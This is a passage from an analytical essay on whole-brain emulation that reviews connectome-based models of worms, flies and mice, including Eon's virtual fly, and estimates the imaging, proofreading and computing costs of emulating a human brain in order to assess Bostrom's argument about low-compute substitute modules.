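The network predicts cortical activity directly from the film, so it stands in for the eye and the relay stations behind it as well as the cortex. Real cortex receives spikes, so to replace the tissue with the network, engineers would have to translate those spikes into something like the original picture or train a new network on recordings from the incoming fibres.

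The network also predicts the responses of excitatory neurons but not inhibitory ones, and it leaves out the signals that visual cortex exchanges with other areas. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have modelled only parts of the mouse visual system during passive viewing. Once trained, the network stops changing, while a mouse's cortex keeps learning.

These limits matter less for studying vision than for emulating a brain, because the network doesn't have to keep an animal alive. A researcher can search the network for the pattern that excites a neuron, then show that pattern to the mouse. For the dependency argument, the project shows that people can fit a network to thousands of cortical neurons at once without first building a brain. It doesn't yet show that they can make a replacement with few resources, because nobody knows the total required and the network has never had to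 drive other neurons.

### Joining learned pieces into a brain

*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, proposes building a whole brain from learned modules. Gwern draws on an old idea of Moravec's, in which engineers model one neuron until they can predict its behavior, replace it with the model, and move on to the next. Gwern would do this region by region, with neural networks trained on whatever data is available.

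The main difficulty is combining different kinds of data from different animals. One mouse might supply recordings of single neurons, another a measurement of activity across the whole brain, and a third part of a connectome. Some regions have hardly any data. Gwern suggests training one large network on all of it, with each piece of data labeled by region and individual. The network could then use what it learned from one brain to fill gaps in another. The shared core for mouse vision already does this kind of transfer on a small scale, although all its data were of the same type.

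The regional models would send each other embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a larger set of data. Low-compute cortical modules would need such summaries in place of individual spikes. During training, each model would have to reproduce its own region's data, and together they would have to reproduce whole-brain measurements, such as the electrical rhythms that scalp electrodes pick up.

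Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" over how to train on global measurements such as scalp recordings. The bigger worry is that these measurements contain so little detail that many different sets of modules could produce the same recording, just as many different brains could have produced the same diary. The proposal might therefore produce a convincing typical brain long before it could copy a particular person's. Gwern is more optimistic, and argues that people's brains are similar enough that a good general model would need only a limited scan of each individual.

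The essay is relevant to Bostrom because it reverses his sequence, starting with learned modules and swapping in realistic simulations as better scans of each region become available. If this worked, engineers would have modules before they had a detailed emulation. The modules might still need a lot of compute, though, since Gwern expects a network for even a single brain to be "truly titanic".

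*NeuroAI for AI Safety* discusses embodied digital twins as another way to get beyond isolated pieces. Researchers would train a model to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour together from what came before, then give it a simulated body in a virtual world. Because the model's movements would change what it sees, each mistake would affect its next input, which would expose errors that never show up when a model only watches films. The survey lists detailed biophysical simulation as a separate approach, and describes it as many years away and computationally very inefficient.

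### A living brain as the test bench

In both projects, realistic inputs came from a living brain, although Bostrom's argument might seem to require building a brain to supply them. The patients' CA3 neurons responded to real pictures, and the mice moved their eyes, ran and varied in alertness. The hippocampal outputs could also be tested in the living brain, because a bad pattern led to worse memory.

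But testing this way is slow. In the 2024 study, patients completed about 112 trials on average, which left only six or seven stimulated trials for each matching category. Roeder and colleagues put their chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination of patient and category at about 10 percent, and say that a well-powered study would take more than ten times as long as a hospital can allow. Someone looking for a thousandfold saving in computing would have to test many simplified versions of a module. With an emulated brain, they could restart from the same state each time and compare the results with and without the substitute.

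A living brain can also make a poor module look better than it is. When a device stimulates a few sites in CA1, the surrounding neurons go on working and may compensate for its mistakes, which they couldn't do if the program had replaced them. Experiments on animals could address this by silencing a patch of cortex and letting a program drive the cells that normally receive the patch's output. They would also allow many more trials than experiments on patients, though only on tasks that mice can do.

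## Worm and fly: nervous systems mapped whole

Researchers have mapped the whole nervous system of a worm and of a fruit fly, so a modeller can look up every neuron that connects to a given one. Recordings from a mouse or a patient, by contrast, cover only some of the cells that send signals to a piece of brain. If the wiring were enough to work out what each part does, the worm and fly brains would be the easiest in which to replace a part with a program that needs less computation.

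### A worm smaller than one module

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count, less than a third as many as one of Bostrom's 1,000-neuron modules. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after years of tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that this first map combines five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. It contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between cells) and 2,000 junctions with muscles. Researchers have since made about ten maps of individual worms.

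The later maps show that mostly the same neurons touch each other in worms of the same age and sex, but up to half of the synapses at those contacts can differ. Nobody knows how much these differences matter. Perhaps a model can get many synapses wrong and still behave like a worm, or each animal compensates for its own wiring in ways that a map doesn't show.

Much of the worm's signalling also bypasses the wiring. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that can drift between cells that no synapse connects. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time while they filmed the rest of the head, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Because of the neuropeptides, the signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring.

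### What the worm models can do

The volunteer project OpenWorm has been building a simulated worm since 2011. The simulated neurons can make the body crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the body sends nothing back to the neurons. BAAIWorm, which a Beijing group published in December 2024 (National Biomedical Imaging Center, *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*), adds this feedback. Its virtual worm smells food and zigzags towards it, and each movement slightly changes what it smells.

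BAAIWorm contains 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with up to 14 types of membrane channel. The team could check only five of these neurons against electrical recordings from real neurons, and gave the others parameters according to their function. The synapse strengths were unknown, so an optimisation program adjusted them until the activity of pairs of model neurons was correlated about as strongly as in recordings. When the team deleted the synapses or gap junctions, the simulated worm had trouble moving forward.

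This is an achievement, but the model's synapses are one set that fits the data, and others might fit equally well. BAAIWorm also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and performs only one behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides. Another model, modWorm, uses the complete connectome. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* reports that the model crawls forwards and backwards, turns and avoids obstacles when the modeller stimulates the right neurons at the right times.

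Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, without modeling the wiring or a body. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. They estimated, from how quickly errors fell with more data, that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### Recording half a worm

The worm is small and transparent, but recordings of its activity are far from complete. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the best recordings at about half the neurons in worms held still and less than a third in worms that can move. (Zanichelli and colleagues say one study recorded about 150 neurons in moving worms, which would also be about half.) The main obstacle is motion. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into loops that no tracking software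 can follow. The recordings are also slow. The 150-neuron study took fewer than two measurements per second, in sessions of 16 minutes.

Electrodes can measure a cell's voltage to the millisecond, but the experimenter has to cut the worm open, hold it still and record one or a few cells at a time. So the properties of most worm neurons are still guesses, even though their connections have been known for 40 years. Computing power is already sufficient. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

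In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed to determine the input-output function of every neuron in the worm by systematically switching neurons on or off with light and recording how the others respond. The experiments would take thousands of hours, and the group has not published a budget.

Interfering with neurons can reveal connection strengths that can't be worked out from recordings alone. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C, and A and B fire together in every recording. When both fire at rate 1, C fires at rate 10, so the two connection strengths add up to 10. They could be 5 and 5, 9 and 1, or 12 and −2, in which case B inhibits C. More recordings of the same kind can't distinguish between these possibilities, but activating A alone can do so in one trial.

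### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and they mostly communicate by spikes, as ours do. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the wiring of a female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, describes a map of a male's entire central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The male map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns the brain's commands into leg and wing movements.

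Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the female map into a simulation of 127,400 point neurons. When one neuron fires, it changes the voltage of each neuron it connects to by

Δv = ± W · n

Here n is the number of synapses between the two cells, counted from the map. The sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second, which software predicts from the appearance of the first neuron's synapses. W, the effect of a single synapse, is the same everywhere and is the model's only free parameter. The other settings, such as the firing threshold, come from earlier work on flies and are the same for every cell.

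The team mostly studied feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest section. When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

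They then compared the model with real flies. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight of them triggered MN9. Five of the ten are also necessary for feeding in real flies, and three of those five were necessary in the model too.

A broader test covered 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. The team bred flies in which light would activate one cell type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and it occurred for ten of them. It also occurred for four of the 95 types for which the model had predicted none. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting no movement would have been right about 92. A better measure is how many of the 14 types that moved the proboscis the model identified.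 It identified ten, with one false positive, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

Nobody knew what role a group of taste neurons that respond to low levels of salt played in feeding. The model also predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and flies behaved the same way.

Two of the model's failures suggest what it leaves out. One cell type, Phantom, triggers proboscis extension in flies but not in the model. Phantom is inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by silencing another inhibitory cell, which frees the feeding circuit to act. That can't happen in the model because all of its neurons are silent until something excites them. Another type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in flies but not in the model. When the team blocked an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved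 as if Usnea had been switched off, so it probably relies on neuropeptides, which the map doesn't show.

### Adding a goal to the wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used a different method to fill in the properties of individual neurons and synapses that the map lacked. They built a network with the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, repeated across the visual field to make tens of thousands of neurons. They then adjusted the missing properties with the methods used to train AI networks until the model could detect motion in films. Although they didn't fit the model to recordings of neurons, its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 studies of real flies.

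As with the retina network trained to predict natural films, a good guess about the goal replaced a lot of measurement. The fly result is also more specific, because the wiring ties each unit in the network to an identified cell type that experimenters can look up and test. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others, as in real brains. A sparse network can perform the task with fewer different sets of connection strengths.

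Motion detection is an easy goal to guess, though, and there is no single task for training a model of a region that stores memories or weighs hunger against danger.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks through a sandpit, cleans its antennae and eats slices of banana. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on social media, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes the company's initial claim. A few days later, the company published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

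The brain is Shiu's model, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints. They alternate in 15-millisecond steps. When sugar touches the fly's leg or dust settles on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for one step, and the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of these neurons control turning, one controls walking speed, and others trigger grooming. MN9 triggers feeding. The body then moves for one step, which changes what the fly senses next.

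The brain model issues commands such as "forward" or "left", and controllers trained to imitate real flies turn them into steps. Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and called the simulated vision somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does.

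*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a few rules could replace the connectome: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same, because the simulated body's controllers can already produce all three behaviors. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the controllers can hide the brain model's mistakes by turning a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step.

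Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington had been working on an illustration of this problem, in which they connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained a separate network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the creature learned to walk like a fly. Srinivas Turaga, who helped to build the vision model that Eon used, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might walk. Eon set its connections by hand instead of training a translator, but in both designs, good walking is weak evidence about the brain model.

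Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, accepted that the result is not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. This seems fair. The original paper is much better evidence for his brain model than the video. In the paper, shuffling the wiring made the feeding response disappear. Eon has not published a similar test with the body attached.

The most serious gap is memory. By Eon's own account, learning, changes in synapses and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The connection strengths in the brain model never change, so a virtual fly that met something bitter at one banana slice would approach the next just as readily. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* also asks about short-term memory. In a real fly, a bump of activity in a ring of neurons marks the direction the animal is facing. Eon hasn't shown that its model has such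 a bump.

Long-term memory would need a stricter test. An experimenter could teach a fly to avoid a smell, map that fly's brain, and see whether a model built from the map avoids the smell without further training. This would test whether the map captures what one animal has learned, not just the wiring that most flies share.

### Why wiring doesn't settle function

Even when a map is perfect, circuits that share it can behave very differently. Suppose two neurons each have ten synapses onto the other. If each synapse passes on 9 percent of the sender's activity, 90 percent of the signal survives each crossing, and only 12 percent remains after 20 crossings. If each synapse passes on 11 percent, the signal grows by a tenth at each crossing and reaches nearly seven times its original size after 20. At exactly 10 percent, the activity stays constant, and the pair can hold a simple memory.

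Feedback makes this problem worse because small errors multiply each time a signal goes round the loop. The feeding circuit is probably a favourable case, since its signal mostly runs forward from the tongue to a muscle. Getting the signs and rough strengths of the connections right may be enough there. A compass circuit, which has to hold its bump of activity in place, tolerates much less error.

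Wiring diagrams also leave questions open for feedforward networks, which have no loops. *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) examines which computations a given wiring diagram rules out, whatever its neurons are like. It concludes that researchers need to know more about the neurons before they can draw useful constraints from the wiring.

Conversely, different connection strengths can produce the same activity. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes 47 simulated versions of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that makes similar inputs easier to tell apart. Four of them had similar activity in their main cells and separated similar inputs about equally well, but their synaptic strengths were very different. In one, a whole class of neurons never fired. An engineer who recorded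 only the main cells couldn't have told these circuits apart, though they might respond differently to an injury or a drug.

*Connectomes*, a September 2026 review, calls a simulation like Shiu's a twin of the wiring. The simulation runs under assumed dynamics in a single state, whereas a living brain changes state with hunger, arousal and experience. The review also warns that wrong guesses about which neurons inhibit others distort the simulated activity, and that the number of synapses between two neurons may not be proportional to the strength of their connection. It therefore considers such models more reliable for populations of neurons than for individual cells.

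### How many neurons one has to record

Researchers may not have to record every neuron. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, theoretical work has shown that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many kinds of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity.

A chain of 100 neurons shows how this is possible. Suppose the map shows the order of the neurons and that two cell types alternate, but not how much of a signal each type passes on. An experimenter gives the first neuron a signal of size 1 and records 0.8 in the second and 0.4 in the third. So the first type passes on 80 percent of the signal it receives, and the second type passes on half. The experimenter can then use the map to predict the activity of the other 97 neurons. Without the map, the two recordings would reveal almost nothing about the rest.

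But if all the neurons in the chain were different, the same recordings would determine only two of 99 unknown quantities. The number of recordings needed therefore depends more on the number of separate unknowns than on the number of neurons. This may be one reason the fly's visual system has been easier to model than the worm. The visual model has 64 cell types for tens of thousands of neurons, while White and colleagues sorted the worm's 302 neurons into 118 classes, so what is learned about one worm neuron applies to few others.

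Activity can sometimes reveal that a connection exists even when it doesn't determine the connection's strength. In the earlier example, the connections from A and B to C added up to 10. If no connection can be stronger than 6, each must be at least 4, so both must exist. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (2020) develops a general theory of synapses whose existence is certain in this way, and its results suggest that large networks contain many of them. The theory also covers silent neurons, which provide less information because their silence shows only that their total input was below the threshold, not how far below.

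The recordings also don't all have to be made at the same time. In *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, Arani (2019) used the activity of only some units to try to reconstruct an artificial network that recognises handwritten digits. This worked with considerably fewer than all the units, and many recordings of small random groups did surprisingly well. That is encouraging for the worm, because researchers can combine recordings from many similar animals. It helps less with copying a particular brain, and Arani still concluded that neuroscientists would need to record far more neurons than they do.

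The best data would come from recording an animal's neural activity and then mapping the same animal's brain. Researchers are doing this with a larval zebrafish, a vertebrate with about 100,000 neurons. They recorded more than 70,000 of those neurons for two hours while the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected that fish's wiring map in about a year.

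### Replacing part of a mapped brain

A whole map ought to make it easier to replace a group of neurons with a program that needs less computation, because engineers can see every connection that crosses the group's boundary and choose a group with as few as possible. A full list of the outside signals that reach a group exists for the fly, but nobody has one for a thousand neighbouring neurons in the cortex.

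Engineers could also test substitutes in a model of the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues have already tested the simplest case, in which a neuron is removed and not replaced. They silenced each of the 200 neurons that respond most to sugar, one at a time, and measured the effect on MN9. Of the 47 neurons that could trigger MN9 in response to sugar, only 14 were also necessary, meaning that silencing any one of them reduced MN9's firing by at least a fifth. A program could probably leave out many of the other 33, but not all at once, since each may make up for the loss of another.

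A program that simulated only the fly's response to sugar could do about 280 times less work than the full model, because even strong sugar activates only 455 of the 127,400 simulated neurons. But this reduction is possible partly because the model is silent at rest. In a living fly, the other neurons are active and may affect feeding, as Phantom's case suggests. The program would also be useless for everything else a fly does.

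Nobody seems to have replaced a mapped group of neurons with a program that needs less computing and keeps the rest of the brain working normally. There is little reason to do this for speed, since the fly's 127,400 point neurons need only about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s at 40 operations per millisecond each, plus some for the synapses. Schons estimates that consumer gaming hardware can run a whole fly brain. BAAIWorm instead uses extra computing to model neurons in detail. People built whole-brain models of the fly before they built simplified modules for it, as Bostrom expected, but this is weak support for his argument because nobody was short of computing power.

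These models aren't yet complete emulations either, so engineers can't learn from them everything that a substitute has to preserve. Shiu's model matches which neurons respond and how the fly behaves, but Shiu and colleagues don't expect its exact firing rates to be right. BAAIWorm matches correlations between neurons and one pattern of movement. Like the simplified version of Blue Brain's circuit, a substitute module fitted to either model would reproduce that model's errors.

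The trained controllers in Eon's fly, the part critics liked least, are the closest thing to a low-compute substitute for a module in a running model of a whole brain. They do a job that takes about 15,000 neurons in a real nerve cord, or 15 of Bostrom's modules, and they work when connected to the brain model. However, they match the movements but not the neurons, and Eon hasn't reported how much computing they use. With the male map, someone could now make a proper comparison by simulating the nerve cord neuron by neuron, training a controller to reproduce its signals to the muscles and the brain, and checking whether the brain model behaves the same with either one attached.

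## What emulating a human brain would take

The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and researchers can't breed people whose neurons glow when active or fire in response to light. Emulating a human brain would require imaging the whole organ, working out how its cells behave from incomplete evidence, and paying for the computers to run the emulation. The total cost depends on how much detail the emulation needs.

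### Levels of detail and the computing they need

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom defined eleven levels of detail for brain emulation. For most of them, they estimated how much processing and memory emulating a human brain in real time would take, and when a million dollars would buy a sufficient machine. Four of these levels matter most here.

| Level | What the model follows | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Million-dollar machine |
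|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10² | 2008 |
| Spiking network | Spikes of single neurons, state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and channels in each compartment | 10²² | 10⁴ | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 |

Bostrom's modules fit best in the top row, although a module has to pass on whatever its neighbours use, which may be more than an average. Modelling populations instead of spiking neurons cuts processing by a factor of 1,000, as in Bostrom's 1997 comparison, but memory by a factor of only 100. Neither factor was measured. Bostrom also co-wrote the roadmap, so its agreement with his earlier figure is not independent support for that figure.

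The dates were too early. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on the general arithmetic that brain simulations use. Its advertised speeds are much higher, but they are for multiplying dense tables of numbers, while a brain's connections are sparse and irregular. Reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take about 15,000 of these chips, which together cost far more than a million dollars.

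### Photographing the whole brain

Mapping a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years, according to a 2023 report cited by Schons from the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume, so mapping one with the same machines would take 240,000 microscope-years, or 24,000 microscopes running for a decade. The largest piece of human brain yet imaged in enough detail for a dense wiring map is a cubic millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of the whole brain.

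Expansion microscopy is the main alternative. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which pulls neighbouring structures apart until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish them. They can also attach coloured labels to particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavakoli and colleagues, who expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of the original tissue in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain, which would swell to about five cubic metres of gel.

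That is slower than electron microscopy, but the method is young and the instruments are much simpler. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin layer of tissue, already scan far faster at coarser resolution, and one such system costs $175,000 to $250,000. Nobody has yet built a microscope at that price that scans fifty times faster than Tavakoli's and resolves the same detail, but one that did would cut the total to about 18,000 microscope-years. Buying enough of them to finish in one year would cost $3 billion to $4.5 billion, not counting labour and chemicals.

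Most of the difficulty comes from resolution. An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE uses powerful X-ray sources and has reached a scanning speed of one cubic millimetre per minute, which would cover a human brain in a little over two years. But its images have a resolution of only 300 nanometres, too coarse to show individual synapses. Improving the resolution from 300 nanometres to 10 would multiply the number of points in the image by 27,000.

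At a resolution of 10 nanometres, an image of one cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points. With two bytes per point, imaging a whole human brain would produce about 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes, or 2.4 million petabytes. The best compression that Zanichelli and colleagues cite would reduce this 128-fold, to about 19,000 petabytes. If the brain has 170 trillion synapses and each takes ten bytes to describe, the finished wiring diagram would fill 1.7 petabytes, less than a millionth of the space the raw images need. A project could trace the neurons as the images arrive and delete most of the images afterwards, but then nobody could go back to correct an error or look for a feature that turned out to matter.

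### Correcting the map

Software that traces neurons through the images still makes mistakes, sometimes cutting one neuron into pieces or joining two that don't touch. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, and the original release contained only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. Correcting 86 billion neurons at 3.5 hours each would take 150 million person-years, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

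Google's PATHFINDER, a tracing program trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognise plausible neuron shapes, reduces this labour about 80-fold, according to Schons. That would still leave almost two million person-years. The small cells of the cerebellum should be quicker to correct than cortical neurons, but even leaving them out would only reduce the total to a fifth.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to trace. Its researchers give each neuron its own combination of proteins, which appears as a distinct colour in expanded tissue, so software can match two fragments of the same cell across a gap. Schons reports that many experts expect automation to solve proofreading in the near term. A human project could hardly start without that, because proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, and a billion-dollar map of a human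 brain would have to cost about one cent per neuron in total.

### Working out how the neurons behave

A perfect map would leave out much of what determines when a neuron fires, and recordings from living people cover almost none of the brain. Microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of tissue, and doctors can't add the genes that make human neurons light up. Surgeons can insert fine probes during an operation, and in one study of eight patients these recorded 596 neurons in total, at most about 100 at a time, typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

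Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect modellers to infer how human neurons behave from their structure and molecules, using rules learned from animals whose brains researchers can both record and map. This seems feasible for the firing itself. The equations for how voltage spreads through a neuron are decades old and have passed many tests, so modellers need to find the right numbers for each cell. They can get some of these from expanded tissue, in which researchers can now label about 20 proteins per sample. Schons warns that hundreds might prove necessary. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that discovered afterwards that it had labelled too few proteins would have to start again with another person's brain.

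Scanners outside the head cover the whole brain of a living person, but only coarsely. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes the most ambitious plan of this kind. Stanford researchers want to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or 140 hours per person, and train an AI model on the data. One of their scanners tracks blood oxygen, which shows where activity occurs but blurs its timing. The other is a helmet that measures magnetic fields to the millisecond but locates their source poorly. According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), volunteers in the first of ten planned campaigns will use the two machines one after the other. The model will therefore have to combine recordings from separate sessions. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project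 to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team was still waiting in November for ethical approval to recruit volunteers.

The Transmitter notes open questions about the project's feasibility and scientific value. Neuroscientists also disagree about what such models could teach them. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) introduces an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, so a scanner that measures their combined activity can't reveal how they connect. Zanichelli and colleagues consider such scans too coarse for emulation. The Stanford model might still help doctors decide which part of a patient's brain to stimulate, one of its intended uses.

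### How synapses change over hours and days

Most large brain models keep their connections fixed or let them vary only briefly. A copy of a human brain built this way might hold a thought for a few seconds through ongoing activity, but it would form no lasting memory of it.

Synapses change at several speeds. Within a second, a synapse that has just passed on a burst of spikes may transmit the next spike more strongly or more weakly, and modellers have good equations for this. Over minutes and hours, synapses can undergo lasting changes in strength. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones. Neuroscientists understand the slower changes less well. These changes involve more of the cell's chemistry, including which genes are active and which proteins the cell makes.

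Hebbian learning and similar rules describe what happens when an experimenter stimulates neurons in a set pattern. Nobody knows how well they hold under the irregular activity of a living brain. The obvious test would be to follow the molecules in the same synapses for several days, but the methods that show this much detail kill the tissue, so each synapse can be imaged only once. Researchers could instead grow many neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and stop each at a different moment. If every measurement cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion, more than all the microscopes in the optimistic calculation above. The number of measurements needed depends on how many types of neuron follow their own rules, and on how much hormones and chemicals such as dopamine alter those rules.

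Errors in these rules could also be hard to notice. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can stop people from forming new memories while leaving them able to talk. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might similarly pass every test in its first minutes and then gradually become less like the person it copied. Engineers could check within seconds whether a substitute module fires like the neurons it replaced, but they would have to run it for days to find out whether it learns like them.

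### A price and a date

Schons estimates that a good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, would take three to eight years and about $100 million. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and the first human one to cost tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later.

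The lower end looks optimistic even by his own figures. When he scales up the cost of mapping a mouse brain at today's prices, the first human wiring map alone comes to about $100 billion. The entire emulation could cost tens of billions only if microscopes, storage or processing became much cheaper. He also scales the cost by 1,000, which is close to the ratio of human to mouse neurons, but microscopes have to image the brain's whole volume, and the ratio of volumes is more than twice as large.

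In May 2026 the Allen Institute also described human emulation as likely a few decades away, and expected it to need something like an entire data centre. The institute's page presents the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, one of whom works there, so it adds little independent support. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could change the dates considerably.

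These estimates are for a generic human brain. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many people, and considers copying one person's memories and character a further, more speculative step.

### Simulations as large as a human brain

Two groups have run simulations with tens of billions of neurons. In Japan, Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses on the K supercomputer. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time, so one second of activity took almost ten minutes. Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai later simulated 86 billion neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors. Their model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Much of the delay came from processors waiting to receive spikes from one another.

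Neither group had a wiring diagram. Yamazaki and colleagues chose connections at random, with probabilities that fell with distance. Lu and colleagues used brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing about two million neurons on average. The scans show roughly how strongly two cubes connect, but not which neuron connects to which. The model would therefore lack any memory that depends on particular synapses.

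Lu's simulated brain signals matched a person's scans well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But the team had adjusted the model's settings to fit such scans, and countless patterns of neuron activity can produce the same signal when averaged over two million neurons. We learn more about a real brain from Shiu's fly model, which is more than 600,000 times smaller, because its wiring came from an animal and its predictions held up when experimenters switched on individual cell types.

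University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* summarises a 2026 review, led by Ruohan Zhang, that includes a scale for digital twins. The scale ranks a model by how much of one living brain researchers can observe and how often they can update the model, rather than by its number of neurons. Adding neurons to Lu's model would therefore do little to raise its rank without better data.

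### Why memory sets the running cost

Suppose the data existed. In the more detailed of two scenarios by Zanichelli and colleagues, each neuron has five compartments and each synapse changes strength over short periods, but nothing learns permanently. The simulation takes 10,000 steps for every second of brain time, and each synapse needs eight operations per step:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8 operations × 10,000 steps = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

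This is about eight times the speed of El Capitan. The neurons themselves add only 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 2 percent.

Most of the computation for synapses is unnecessary. If a neuron fires once a second, each of its synapses has nothing new to transmit in 9,999 of the 10,000 steps. A program can ignore the synapse until a spike arrives, then calculate in one go how its state has faded since the previous spike. If that takes 100 operations, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the total falls more than fortyfold, to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The saving would be smaller in practice, because computers are slow at fetching scattered data. But programmers can make it without knowing what any circuit does or having a working brain to test it on, so it was reasonable for Bostrom to expect some savings early.

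At full speed, about 5,000 H100 chips could do this much arithmetic. But each chip has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and 170 trillion synapses at ten bytes each take up 1.7 petabytes, so storing them takes roughly 20,000 chips. Schons arrives at the same number of chips for a human simulation, with one to three petabytes of memory. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour, and three quarters of the chips' processing power goes unused.

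Ten bytes per synapse is a guess, but not an excessive one. Identifying which of 86 billion neurons a synapse targets takes nearly five bytes, and the rest has to hold the synapse's strength and recent history. Lu's processors had about 224 terabytes of memory in total, or just under five bytes for each of the much simpler synapses they simulated.

### What substitute modules would save

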